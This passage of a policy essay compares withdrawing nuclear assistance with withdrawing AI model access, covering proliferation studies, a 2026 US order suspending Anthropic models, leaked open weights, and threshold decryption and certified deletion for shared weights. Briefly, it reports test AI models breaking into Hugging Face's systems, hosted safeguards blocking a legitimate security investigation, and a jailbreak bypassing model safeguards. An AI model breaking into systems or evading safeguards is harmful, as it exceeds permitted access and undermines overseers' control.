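The answer depends on whether an unfinished reactor counts as a power programme. If it does, countries with power programmes were more than twice as likely to start seeking a bomb. But these countries were also richer and more industrial, and after Miller adjusted for that, their odds were only about 1.4 times as high, a difference he could not distinguish from chance. With four cases, he could easily have missed a real effect, and he acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power.

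Power programmes did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Of the nine countries that sought a bomb while they had a power programme, four succeeded (44%), compared with three of the eight that had none (38%). If North Korea, which briefly had power reactors under construction, is counted in the first group, the rates become 50% and about 29%, so the comparison depends on how one country is classified.

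Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also makes building one politically harder. Power reactors attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and depend on supplies that other governments can cut off. Countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of years if they had a power programme and 9% if they did not. He also examined sixty declassified American intelligence assessments. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15% of assessments of countries with power reactors and 52% of the others.

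The intelligence figures are less reassuring than they look. Analysts overestimated the programmes of countries with power reactors 48% of the time, compared with 15% for other countries, so they were more suspicious of the first group but not much more accurate about it. Governments also choose which assessments to declassify and may be slow to release the worst mistakes.

Taiwan fits Miller's argument about leverage well. But he deliberately left out research reactors, and India, Taiwan, South Africa and Iran all received one. His results therefore do not contradict the claim that a reactor like CIRUS is dangerous. The supplier of a research reactor has less leverage, because a country can lose one without losing any electricity.

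### Countries that want a bomb also ask for help

A government that wants nuclear weapons has a good reason to seek civil nuclear help, so in all these comparisons, recipients may be more likely to build a bomb even if the help has no effect.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries want a bomb, that one in five of those will build one whatever happens, and that nobody else will. If 15 of the 20 sign civil nuclear agreements, but only 20 of the other 80 do, then on average 3 of the 35 signatories will end up with a bomb, compared with 1 of the 65 other countries. Signing an agreement appears to multiply the risk more than fivefold, although it has no effect.

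The bias can also make help look safer than it is. Suppliers may refuse countries they suspect, as the Soviet Union and China both refused Egypt, and the recipients would then be unusually trustworthy. But Kroenig found in other work that suppliers tend to give sensitive help to countries with which they share an enemy, and those countries have more reason than most to want a bomb.

Researchers can control for motives they can measure, such as having a powerful rival. Kroenig also matched recipients with non-recipients similar in wealth, alliances and other respects, which produced the third estimate in his results. But matching cannot account for a secret wish for a bomb. Comparing only countries that already had weapons programmes comes closer to accounting for it, and in that comparison the estimated effect of sensitive help fell by almost half, to 4.4 times. The fall is consistent with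 motive explaining part of the larger figure, but the ranges overlap so much that it could be due to chance.

As another partial remedy, Miller measured a country's reactors in one year and checked whether a weapons programme started the next, so that he would not mistake a result of the programme for its cause. But governments plan more than a year ahead. Sweden had weapons in mind when it began its nuclear programme in the late 1940s, and France chose a type of power reactor suited to making weapons-grade plutonium. In half of the ten countries where Miller found overlapping power and weapons programmes, the weapons programme came first.

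Nobody can assign reactors to countries at random, so no statistical method will remove this problem entirely. Case histories can help because they sometimes show when a government decided to seek weapons. China's leaders had already decided to build a bomb when Soviet aid arrived, so the aid could only have affected how soon they got one.

### When help gets in the way

*Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans, 2011) describes work by Alexander Montgomery and Philipp Bleek that found nuclear help was associated with less success in acquiring nuclear weapons. In some of Bleek's models, countries that received civil help were significantly less likely to acquire the bomb. Bleek did not believe help could have this effect and suspected he had left out some other factor.

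Montgomery got a similar result and took it more seriously. Suppliers often fail to pass on the tacit knowledge that makes equipment useful, and a badly organised recipient may learn only how to operate the plant it receives. This explains why help might achieve little, but not, by itself, why a country would do worse with help than without it.

Hymans bases an explanation on Yugoslavia, which received help from both sides in the Cold War. In 1956 the Soviet Union agreed to build it a 6.5-megawatt heavy-water reactor and supply the fuel without conditions. In 1960 the United States offered a smaller reactor and $150,000 of equipment for a laboratory that could extract plutonium on an experimental scale. Norwegian engineers began teaching reprocessing in 1962, and Yugoslav scientists separated their first small quantities of plutonium in 1966. A secret American estimate from 1964 listed Yugoslavia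 among eleven countries that could make nuclear weapons or would soon be able to.

In 1974 President Josip Broz Tito ordered a weapons project. It lasted until 1987 but made no progress, because Yugoslavia's nuclear programme had already been declining for years when it began. Hymans mainly blames bad management for the decline, but argues that foreign help made it worse by helping the best scientists emigrate. Yugoslavia strictly controlled emigration in the 1950s, and a foreign fellowship was one of the few ways to leave. Dragoljub Jovanović, a physicist who had quarrelled with the head of the main nuclear institute, urged his students to go while they were young. The best of them, including his son, used scholarships connected with Atoms for Peace to build careers in North America. Another physicist, Vladimir Glaser, moved permanently in 1957 to CERN, the European physics laboratory near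 Geneva.

Scientists who came home could also be harder to control. Hymans draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote that people unhappy with an organisation can stay loyal, complain or leave. A physicist with an international reputation has more to lose from years of secret work he cannot publish, and he can complain more freely if a foreign laboratory would hire him. Managers may then stop trusting their best people. Jovan Jovanovich, who left for North America in 1955, wanted to return but noticed that few returning scientists were getting leading jobs.

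It is hard to say how much this hurt Yugoslavia. The country sent 440 scientists abroad for training in the 1950s, and Hymans believes that most came back, although he has no exact figure. Some of those who stayed abroad were theorists who might never have worked on a bomb. He does not claim that Yugoslavia would have succeeded without foreign help, and he expects the effect to be weak in countries as large as China and India, which can spare more people.

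Emigrants can also return with what they have learned, as Abdul Qadeer Khan did when he went home to Pakistan. But if Hymans is right, Western laboratories limited Yugoslavia's programme more by hiring its physicists than they would have by sending them home.

### No measure of withdrawal

Sensitive help probably makes a bomb more likely in a country that wants one. The evidence on research reactors and training is contradictory, and power stations have no clear effect. Most recipients of each kind of help did not build a bomb.

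None of this shows what happens when a supplier stops helping. Kroenig's variable records whether a country has ever received sensitive assistance, so a country that received it once counts as a recipient from then on. China still counts as one in 1964, four years after the last Soviet experts left, and Taiwan still counts as one after it shut its reactor. A list of signed agreements does not show whether the supplier kept its promises. Miller counted reactors, but a reactor can close while the people who ran it keep working elsewhere.

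A direct test would compare countries that lost their help with similar countries that kept it, tracking their engineers as well as their plants. But cutoffs have been few, and suppliers rarely imposed them at random. The United States put pressure on Taiwan because it suspected a weapons programme, and Canada stopped helping India after India's nuclear test. If countries that lost their help were more likely to build a bomb, the cutoff might have provoked them, or the supplier might have been right to suspect them.

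## AI access withdrawn: hosted models and published weights

After refusing China the model bomb, Moscow took almost fourteen months to bring home its last nuclear experts. The United States government ended foreign access to two AI models in one evening, on 12 June 2026, and by 1 July one of them was back worldwide. The government could act this fast because users had only hosted access, while the weights stayed with the American developer, Anthropic, and the cloud companies that run its models. Developers who tried to withdraw a model after other people had downloaded the weights never got all the copies back.

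### The order of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company announced that about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, would join the project. A week later it released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners.

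At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick required a licence for any export or transfer of the models to a foreign person "wherever located" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

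The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. Weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws when Anthropic tested them. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but some of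 the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, according to press reports cited in Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* (2026).

The two sides also disagree about what came before the letter. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

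The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department often does this for chip sales to named Chinese buyers, but had never done so for every foreigner. Export control experts told Reuters that the export regulations do not control remote access, which is how customers use such models. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to. Anthropic objected to the order but cut off access within hours.

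### Back in stages

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on a list, including their foreign employees, and kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
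| 9 June | Available worldwide | Small group of partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved for listed US organisations |
| 1 July | Available worldwide | Listed US organisations |
| September | Available worldwide | EU cybersecurity agency is testing it |

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

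Anthropic used the 18 days to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Because Anthropic hosted the model, the new classifier applied to every user when Fable 5 returned.

Hosted access to a model, like the Argonne courses, can pass on knowledge that the host cannot take back. Glasswing partners kept the list of flaws they had found, and anyone who had used Fable 5 kept its answers. Those answers can help with distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a stronger one. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council writes that Chinese laboratories almost certainly used distillation to catch up with American models. But a student model usually falls short of its teacher,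 and a host can watch for suspicious requests. The Council writes that Fable 5 automatically limited its responses when it detected distillation attempts.

### European bodies at the back of the queue

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was about to join Project Glasswing. NATO was also part of the project's expansion. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists both among the bodies that lost access on 12 June.

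ENISA probably lost an offer of access in June rather than a working service. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes months of negotiation over the terms of the agency's access. ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). It is unclear whether NATO had started using the model.

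The order explains only part of ENISA's wait of about three months, because it was in force for less than three weeks. After 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government before extending Mythos 5 to foreign partners. By the time ENISA could test Mythos 5, there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not get.

European governments also had to bargain with Washington, since Anthropic could not restore their access by itself. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and learned there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web. The European Commission opened its own talks.

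Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees with the many European politicians who called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Americans lost the models too, and the government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw them from everyone. He thinks officials singled out foreigners because export control was the only strong legal tool they could use immediately, and it applies to foreigners. In the 1990s the United States similarly restricted exports of strong encryption while leaving Americans free to use it.

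Christakis is probably right about the shutdown, but the return of Mythos 5 was less even-handed. American organisations got it back first, and an agency of America's allies had to wait until September. Whatever Lutnick intended, a European government deciding how far to rely on American models would care where it came in that order.

### What other governments said and proposed

A European Commission spokesperson responded that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes politicians from several countries. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's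 AI minister, called AI capability the central question for national security and defence.

Most of the proposals that followed were for building new models:

- Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.
- The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called for European frontier models, a share of publicly funded computing power to train them, and a preference for European suppliers in government purchasing.
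- In Britain, companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.
- Two researchers in Sweden, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, proposed that mid-sized economies train models together and share control of them.

The French council also considered a cheaper remedy, hosting American models in French data centres. It concluded that this might help France in negotiations with Washington but would not stop an American company, which would still control the model, from switching off its service.

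Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told Nolan that Europe would do better with smaller, more efficient models than by racing to catch up, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would be worth the cost. The Commission also kept trying to improve access to foreign models, and is working with ENISA on a plan that includes a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

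The order had a limited effect on European policy. It mainly gave people who already wanted European models a much better argument. The Commission had published its European Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the cutoff, so, like South Africa's enrichment plant, it was not a response to a refusal. The package aims at about €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, though the Commission has not settled who will pay. The practical loss was also small, because Europeans had had Fable 5 for only three days and could still use Anthropic's older models.

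Such models would also be hard to build. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has about a tenth as much AI computing power in operation as the United States, and expect a large gap to remain through 2030. They propose training one model across data centres in several countries, but acknowledge that nobody has shown that the newest techniques for this work at the scale of the largest models.

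A country can reduce its dependence more quickly by downloading a model whose developer has published the weights. RUSI, a British defence institute, expects American restrictions to push more countries to do this and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such models may be some months behind the best, but no foreign government can switch off the copies a country runs itself.

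A host can also refuse particular requests. In July 2026 AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. To investigate, the company had to submit large amounts of real attack code to an AI model. It tried hosted models first, but their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own machines and finished in hours. This also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive data within the company. Hugging Face depends on people sharing weights, so it had an interest in showing that they are useful, but other defenders could face the same problem.

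### When the developer changes its mind

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model that can produce up to 45 minutes of conversation between as many as four voices. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft (2025) announced that people had used the model in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose, and that the company had removed the code for generating speech. Microsoft also took down the largest version.

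By then other people had copies. A user had uploaded the largest version to Hugging Face on 4 September, within about a day of Microsoft's removal. A later Hugging Face collection, *vibevoice-models*, still offers it under the original licence. Volunteers have also done some of the maintenance that Microsoft stopped doing. Another page, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, provides the model in an updated format that works with a widely used software library.

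To limit misuse, Microsoft had added a spoken notice that AI had generated the audio, put a hidden watermark in the sound, and logged requests to detect abuse. The collection's maintainers write that all these measures are built into the weights and survive in their copy. That cannot be true of the logging, which depends on the software that runs the weights, so someone with a private copy can run it without a log.

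Two earlier cases suggest that acting faster would not have helped much. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* found that several people had downloaded the model by then and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub. Nobody had shown that the model was dangerous, so people had little reason to respect the withdrawal.

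In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. About a week after it began taking requests, someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and they spread through online AI communities, according to The Verge Today's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*. The post used a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers. Because no central website holds the file, removing the link from one site doesn't delete the copies or stop people from sharing them. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks*, someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, supposedly to "save bandwidth".

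LLaMA's case is the closest of the three to sharing weights with selected recipients. Meta chose who got the weights, but a single leak made them available to people it hadn't chosen. A government would guard a secret model far better than thousands of researchers guarded LLaMA, so the case is little evidence of how likely such a leak would be. It does show that the original supplier can do little after a leak.

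### What a licence or a takedown can still do

Microsoft published VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the work and has no clause for withdrawing that permission. People who downloaded the LLaMA torrent never had Meta's permission. Meta therefore had a much stronger legal position than Microsoft, but copies of both models stayed in circulation.

The difference matters more for open use than for private use. A company with customers and investors will hesitate to build a product on weights it has no right to use, because the owner could sue and customers might leave. A developer can preserve this threat by writing conditions into the licence and ending it if a user breaks them. But it has to detect the breach first, which is hard when a hobbyist or a criminal runs the model in private. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects weights,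 since a training process, not a person, sets the numbers.

Taking a model down from the main websites has a similar, limited effect. It hinders casual users, breaks software that downloads the model automatically, and cuts users off from the developer's future versions and fixes. AI has been improving so quickly that an old copy soon falls behind newer models, and falling behind may matter more to a company than any lawsuit. Someone who wants to make fake voices, though, may be satisfied with an old copy for years.

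Governments have stronger powers than developers, but they also lack a reliable way to take back copies that others already hold. Christakis writes that the United States has no general authority to recall AI software in the way it regulates drugs. Export controls can forbid a company from sending weights abroad. The licence rule in Lutnick's letter also covered re-export, meaning a transfer from one foreign country to another, so a foreign company that passed on controlled weights would risk American penalties. That threat works on companies that do business in the United States, but much less well on a foreign government that has decided to keep its copy, because American courts cannot send officers to search that government's computers.

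## How threshold decryption of shared weights works, and what it cannot undo

No legal tool can reliably get decrypted weights back, so states that share a model have to control who can decrypt it. Forethought's January 2026 proposal would let any six of the nine founding members of a joint AI project decrypt the weights together. The American order of June 2026 gave other governments another reason to want this kind of shared custody.

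### Keys and votes

Those six need not include the United States. However, a release takes two-thirds of the votes, which are allocated by ownership, and the United States would have 52%, enough to veto it. The other eight founders would together own 15% of the project, countries that accept its limits on training would get another 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale.

Any six of the nine founders can use their keys together to decrypt the file. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave out the United States. Any of those 28 groups that had a copy of the encrypted file could decrypt it even after the United States voted no. Doing so would break the agreement, but the encryption would not prevent it.

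The founders could close this gap by dividing the key shares unequally. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, names Shamir's Secret Sharing as a possible method for dividing the key. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) gives the example of a company whose president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one. Suppose the United States held four shares and each of the other eight founders held one, and decryption required nine of the 12. The United States would then need five partners, and the other founders could not decrypt the weights without it.

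| Key rule | Can the other founders decrypt without the US? | Who can block decryption? |
|---|---|---|
| One share each, six of nine needed | Yes, any six of them | Any four founders |
| Four shares for the US, nine of 12 needed | No | The US alone, or any four others |
| One share each, all nine needed | No | Any one founder |

The United States could block decryption if it held a veto, but not if the founders held equal shares and fewer than all of them were needed. If every share were required, nobody could ever decrypt the file after one founder lost its share, even though this rule looks safest.

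Even the unequal shares would not enforce the whole voting rule. If the eight smaller founders owned equal stakes, the United States and five of them would have 61% of the votes, enough to decrypt the weights but not to approve a release. Stakes would also change as countries bought in, so the founders would have to issue new key shares to match.

The draft treaty at the end of the note has a bigger gap, because it does not mention encrypted weights and drops the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree. A release therefore needs only two-thirds of the votes. Companies can buy stakes but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23% that is for sale, and only countries' stakes counted toward the vote, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, which is enough to approve a release alone.

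Encrypting a stored file also does not protect copies in use. A data centre that trains or runs a model normally has the readable weights in its memory, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Forethought therefore proposes data-centre kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. The proposal's author doubts that Washington would accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy them. Either measure would stop computers from running the model, but would not recover weights that someone had already copied. The author has also become more hesitant about an international project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI safe.

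### How Shamir's scheme divides a key

Shamir began with a puzzle from a mathematics textbook. Eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. They need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Nine founders who wanted to require at least six of them to be present would need 126 padlocks and 56 keys each.

Shamir replaced the locks with points on a line. A dealer chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each member a different point on it. Any two members can draw the line and read off the secret, because two points fix a straight line. A member acting alone cannot, because infinitely many lines pass through one point.

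Suppose three members share the secret 7, and any two of them should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line 7 + 5x. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 12, 17 and 22, so the first member gets 12, the second gets 0 and the third gets 5.

The first and third members can now recover the secret. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the value goes from 12 to 5, a change of −7, which is the same as 10 modulo 17. Dividing 10 by the two steps gives a slope of 5. Going back one step from the first member's point, to x = 0, gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7.

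The first member cannot do this alone. A share of 12 means the secret and the slope add up to 12 modulo 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, so all of them remain equally likely, however much computing power the member has. Ordinary arithmetic would leak information. If everyone knew the slope was a positive whole number, the member could tell from a share of 12 that the secret was below 12.

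To require six shares for decryption, the dealer uses a curve with powers of x up to x⁵, which six points determine, and gives out nine points. The modulus must be a prime larger than the secret. Each share is about as long as the secret, so dividing the weights directly would give every founder a share as large as the whole model. It is more practical to encrypt the weights with a short file key and divide only the key. The guarantee against unlimited computing power then applies only to the key, and the encrypted weights are only as safe as the cipher.

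The internet already relies on such a scheme. *Secret Sharing*, a textbook chapter, describes seven people around the world who hold parts of the root key for DNSSEC, the system that authenticates internet addresses. Any five can rebuild the key if a disaster destroys the sites that normally store it.

### Decrypting without rebuilding the key

When members combine their shares this way, the whole key exists briefly on one machine. Shamir imagined a device for signing company cheques that read three executives' cards, rebuilt the signature key and then destroyed it. That works if everyone trusts the device. Governments that distrust one another would have to agree on whose machine to use, and whoever controlled it could keep the key.

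Threshold decryption removes the step of combining the secret key in one place. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes members who carry out a cryptographic operation together while the key remains divided. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) gives distrust of the recipient's decryption device as one reason to use this approach.

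*Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2019) credits the cryptographers Desmedt and Frankel with a threshold version of ElGamal encryption based on Shamir's secret-sharing scheme. In ElGamal, the sender multiplies the message by a mask and sends the result with a number c. Anyone who can raise c to the power of the secret key can recover the mask and divide it out. If the key is 7, the members sharing it need c⁷ to decrypt the message.

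The first and third members hold the shares 12 and 5. For this pair, the secret always equals 10 times the first share plus 8 times the third, modulo 17. Here, 10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. The first member computes c¹², the third computes c⁵, and they reveal only these results. Anyone can then calculate (c¹²)¹⁰ × (c⁵)⁸ = c¹⁶⁰. The scheme uses numbers whose powers repeat every 17 steps, so c¹⁶⁰ equals c⁷. The two members have removed the mask without revealing their shares or learning that the key is 7.

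With numbers this small, an outsider could find the shares by trying every power. Real schemes use numbers so large that ordinary computers cannot find the shares, though a large quantum computer could.

In Shamir's version, the dealer who chooses the line also knows the secret. Brandão and Peralta include methods for the members to generate the key together, so that nobody ever holds all of it.

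To release a file of weights, the founders jointly decrypt its file key. The recipient uses that key to decrypt the model, while the founders' joint key stays divided among them. This release is irreversible, but it does not give the recipient the next model if the founders encrypt each one with a new file key. Threshold decryption also avoids rebuilding the joint key on one machine, whose owner could then unlock every model the founders had encrypted with it.

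Researchers already use the method on smaller problems. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), several sites fit a model of lymphoma survival to encrypted data, and the results matched those from unencrypted data to within two trillionths. Decryption in this version needs every site's key share, so any site can block it by refusing. A model can also run without anyone releasing readable weights, either as a hosted service or, far more slowly, by computing on encrypted data.

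Common standards are still some way off. NIST lists 60 proposed schemes that teams previewed in three rounds, the last ending in October 2026. Most are for digital signatures, but a few, including Adamas and THQC, are for threshold decryption that should withstand quantum computers. Full submissions, with code and test results, come next, but NIST has not yet confirmed the deadlines.

### What members can change before decryption

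As long as nobody has recovered the secret, the members can replace their shares without changing the secret. They choose a line through zero, such as 3x, and each member adds the line's value at their own point to their share.

| Member | Old share | Added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Second | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Third | 5 | 9 | 14 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 8x, which still crosses the axis at 7. But an old share no longer works with a new one. A thief who stole the first member's old share, 12, and later the third member's new share, 14, would calculate a slope of 1 and a secret of 11. If the founders refresh their shares every few months, a spy has to steal six between refreshes.

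This protection depends on members destroying their old shares. The old 12 and the old 5 still give 7, however often the group has refreshed its shares since. Under the rule of six, at least four of the nine founders must destroy their old shares, because six surviving old shares would be enough to decrypt the weights.

A new founder can join by receiving the value at an unused point, which leaves everyone else's share unchanged. When a founder leaves, the others can refresh their shares without giving the leaver a new one. The leaver's old share is then useless unless five other old shares still exist.

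The founders cannot recall the encrypted file once a member has downloaded it. The member can keep its copy and wait, and encrypting the weights again with a new key does not affect that copy. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a later key leak or an advance in code-breaking could expose such data. Handing out encrypted copies is therefore as irreversible as decrypting them, but much less dangerous while the cipher holds and the key stays divided.

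A member who has already recovered the secret, 7, still knows it. Refreshing changes the shares but not the secret, and choosing a new secret protects only what the group encrypts afterwards. Similarly, once six founders have helped a seventh decrypt a model, they can refresh their shares, expel the seventh and encrypt every future model with a new key, but the seventh can still run the model it has.

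### Proofs of erasure

The founders might ask the recipient to delete the weights and prove it, but Chung and colleagues note that no general proof of deletion is possible for ordinary data.

Cryptographers have found a partial way around this for devices with a known storage limit. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) explains the basic method. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill all its writable memory, then asks for the data back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that returns it correctly must have overwritten everything it held before.

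The proof fails if the device can store data elsewhere. *Almost Universal Hash Families are also Storage Enforcing* (2012), which offers a version for sensors, computer peripherals and other small devices, therefore requires that the device have no network access to outside storage, a reasonable condition for a sensor on a workbench. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) aims to loosen that condition. It considers using proofs of space, a related technique in which a computer shows that it has set aside a certain amount of memory. But to prove an amount m, existing versions need memory that grows in proportion to m log m, so a large part of the device's memory could be left out of the proof.

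Erasure is much harder to verify for a government than for a sensor. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive. The verifier would need to know about every drive the government owned and isolate each one from the others. The government would also lose everything else on the machines it erased unless it first moved that data to other storage, and it could move the weights along with the data.

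Proofs of erasure could help with narrower jobs, such as checking that particular machines hold no weights before they leave a guarded building, but they can't show that a state has no copy anywhere. No one has since found a general fix for ordinary data. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, September 2026) still starts from the fact that a dishonest server can copy an ordinary encrypted file without anyone noticing.

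### Certified deletion with quantum states

Quantum physics offers stronger proof of deletion, because nobody can in general copy an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare their method to a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe unopened, without ever having had the key, has given up the contents even if they get the key later. Quantum encryption can give the same assurance for a file, whereas the holder of an ordinary encrypted file could return it and keep a copy.

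In their scheme, the sender prepares a string of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Each qubit stores a random bit in one of two ways, and only the sender knows which. Measuring a qubit the matching way reads the bit, while measuring it the other way gives a random answer and destroys the bit. The sender uses the bits stored in the first way to mask the message.

To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in the second way and reports the results. The sender checks the results for the qubits that were stored in the second way. An honest recipient gets all of these right, and the measurement destroys the bits that masked the message. A recipient who had measured everything in the first way, to save the message, would have to guess these results, and the chance of guessing 20 correctly is about one in a million.

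The recipient must delete the quantum file before getting the key. Broadbent and Islam explain that someone who had both could read the message without disturbing the file, and then produce a convincing proof of deletion. Certified deletion can therefore show that a founder has given up its chance to decrypt a model, but not that it no longer has a model it already decrypted.

Certified deletion could still be useful to the founders, most of all for their key shares. In *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion*, Bartusek and Raizes (2024) designed threshold schemes in which the shares are quantum states and members can prove they have destroyed them. The secret stays safe even if an adversary keeps acquiring shares over the years, as long as the number it has not provably deleted stays below the threshold. Founders who refreshed their shares could then prove to one another that the old ones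 were gone.

The keys and qubits required have been a serious obstacle to certified deletion. *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026) notes that Broadbent and Islam's scheme needs a new secret key for every message, at least as long as the message. Later schemes work with public keys, but those that met the standard definition of security without idealised assumptions typically needed on the order of a hundred qubits per bit, and more for higher levels of security. In October 2026 Chung and colleagues reduced this to little more than one qubit per bit for long messages.

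At that rate, a two-terabyte model would still take about 16 trillion qubits, and the recipient would have to preserve them for as long as it wanted to be able to decrypt the model. No existing quantum memory comes close to doing this. The founders could instead encode only the file key in qubits, which would take perhaps tens of thousands of them. But the recipient could then keep an ordinary encrypted copy of the weights after deleting the key, and that copy would be safe only until someone broke the cipher.

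In Kalai and Raizes's scheme, only the server storing the data needs a quantum computer. The owner can use an ordinary one to upload the data, check that nobody has stolen it, and retrieve it while making the server delete its copy. The scheme's security depends on a mathematical problem called learning with errors being hard even for quantum computers. The server can record the ordinary messages it exchanges with the owner during the upload, so the scheme probably cannot protect the data from an adversary with unlimited computing power.

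Experiments are far behind the theory. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (2023) reports a laboratory demonstration of Broadbent and Islam's protocol, with the information stored in the twist of photons. Keeping a quantum file intact for years in a government vault would be much harder than running the protocol once.

*Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) distinguishes certified deletion, which withdraws access to data, from key leasing, which withdraws the ability to compute something. A founder could hold a leased decryption key in quantum form and later prove that it had given the key up. But if it had already used the key to decrypt the weights, it would have an ordinary file that it could copy freely, and returning the key would not affect that file.

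## Comparing nuclear know-how with model weights, and deciding whether to wait

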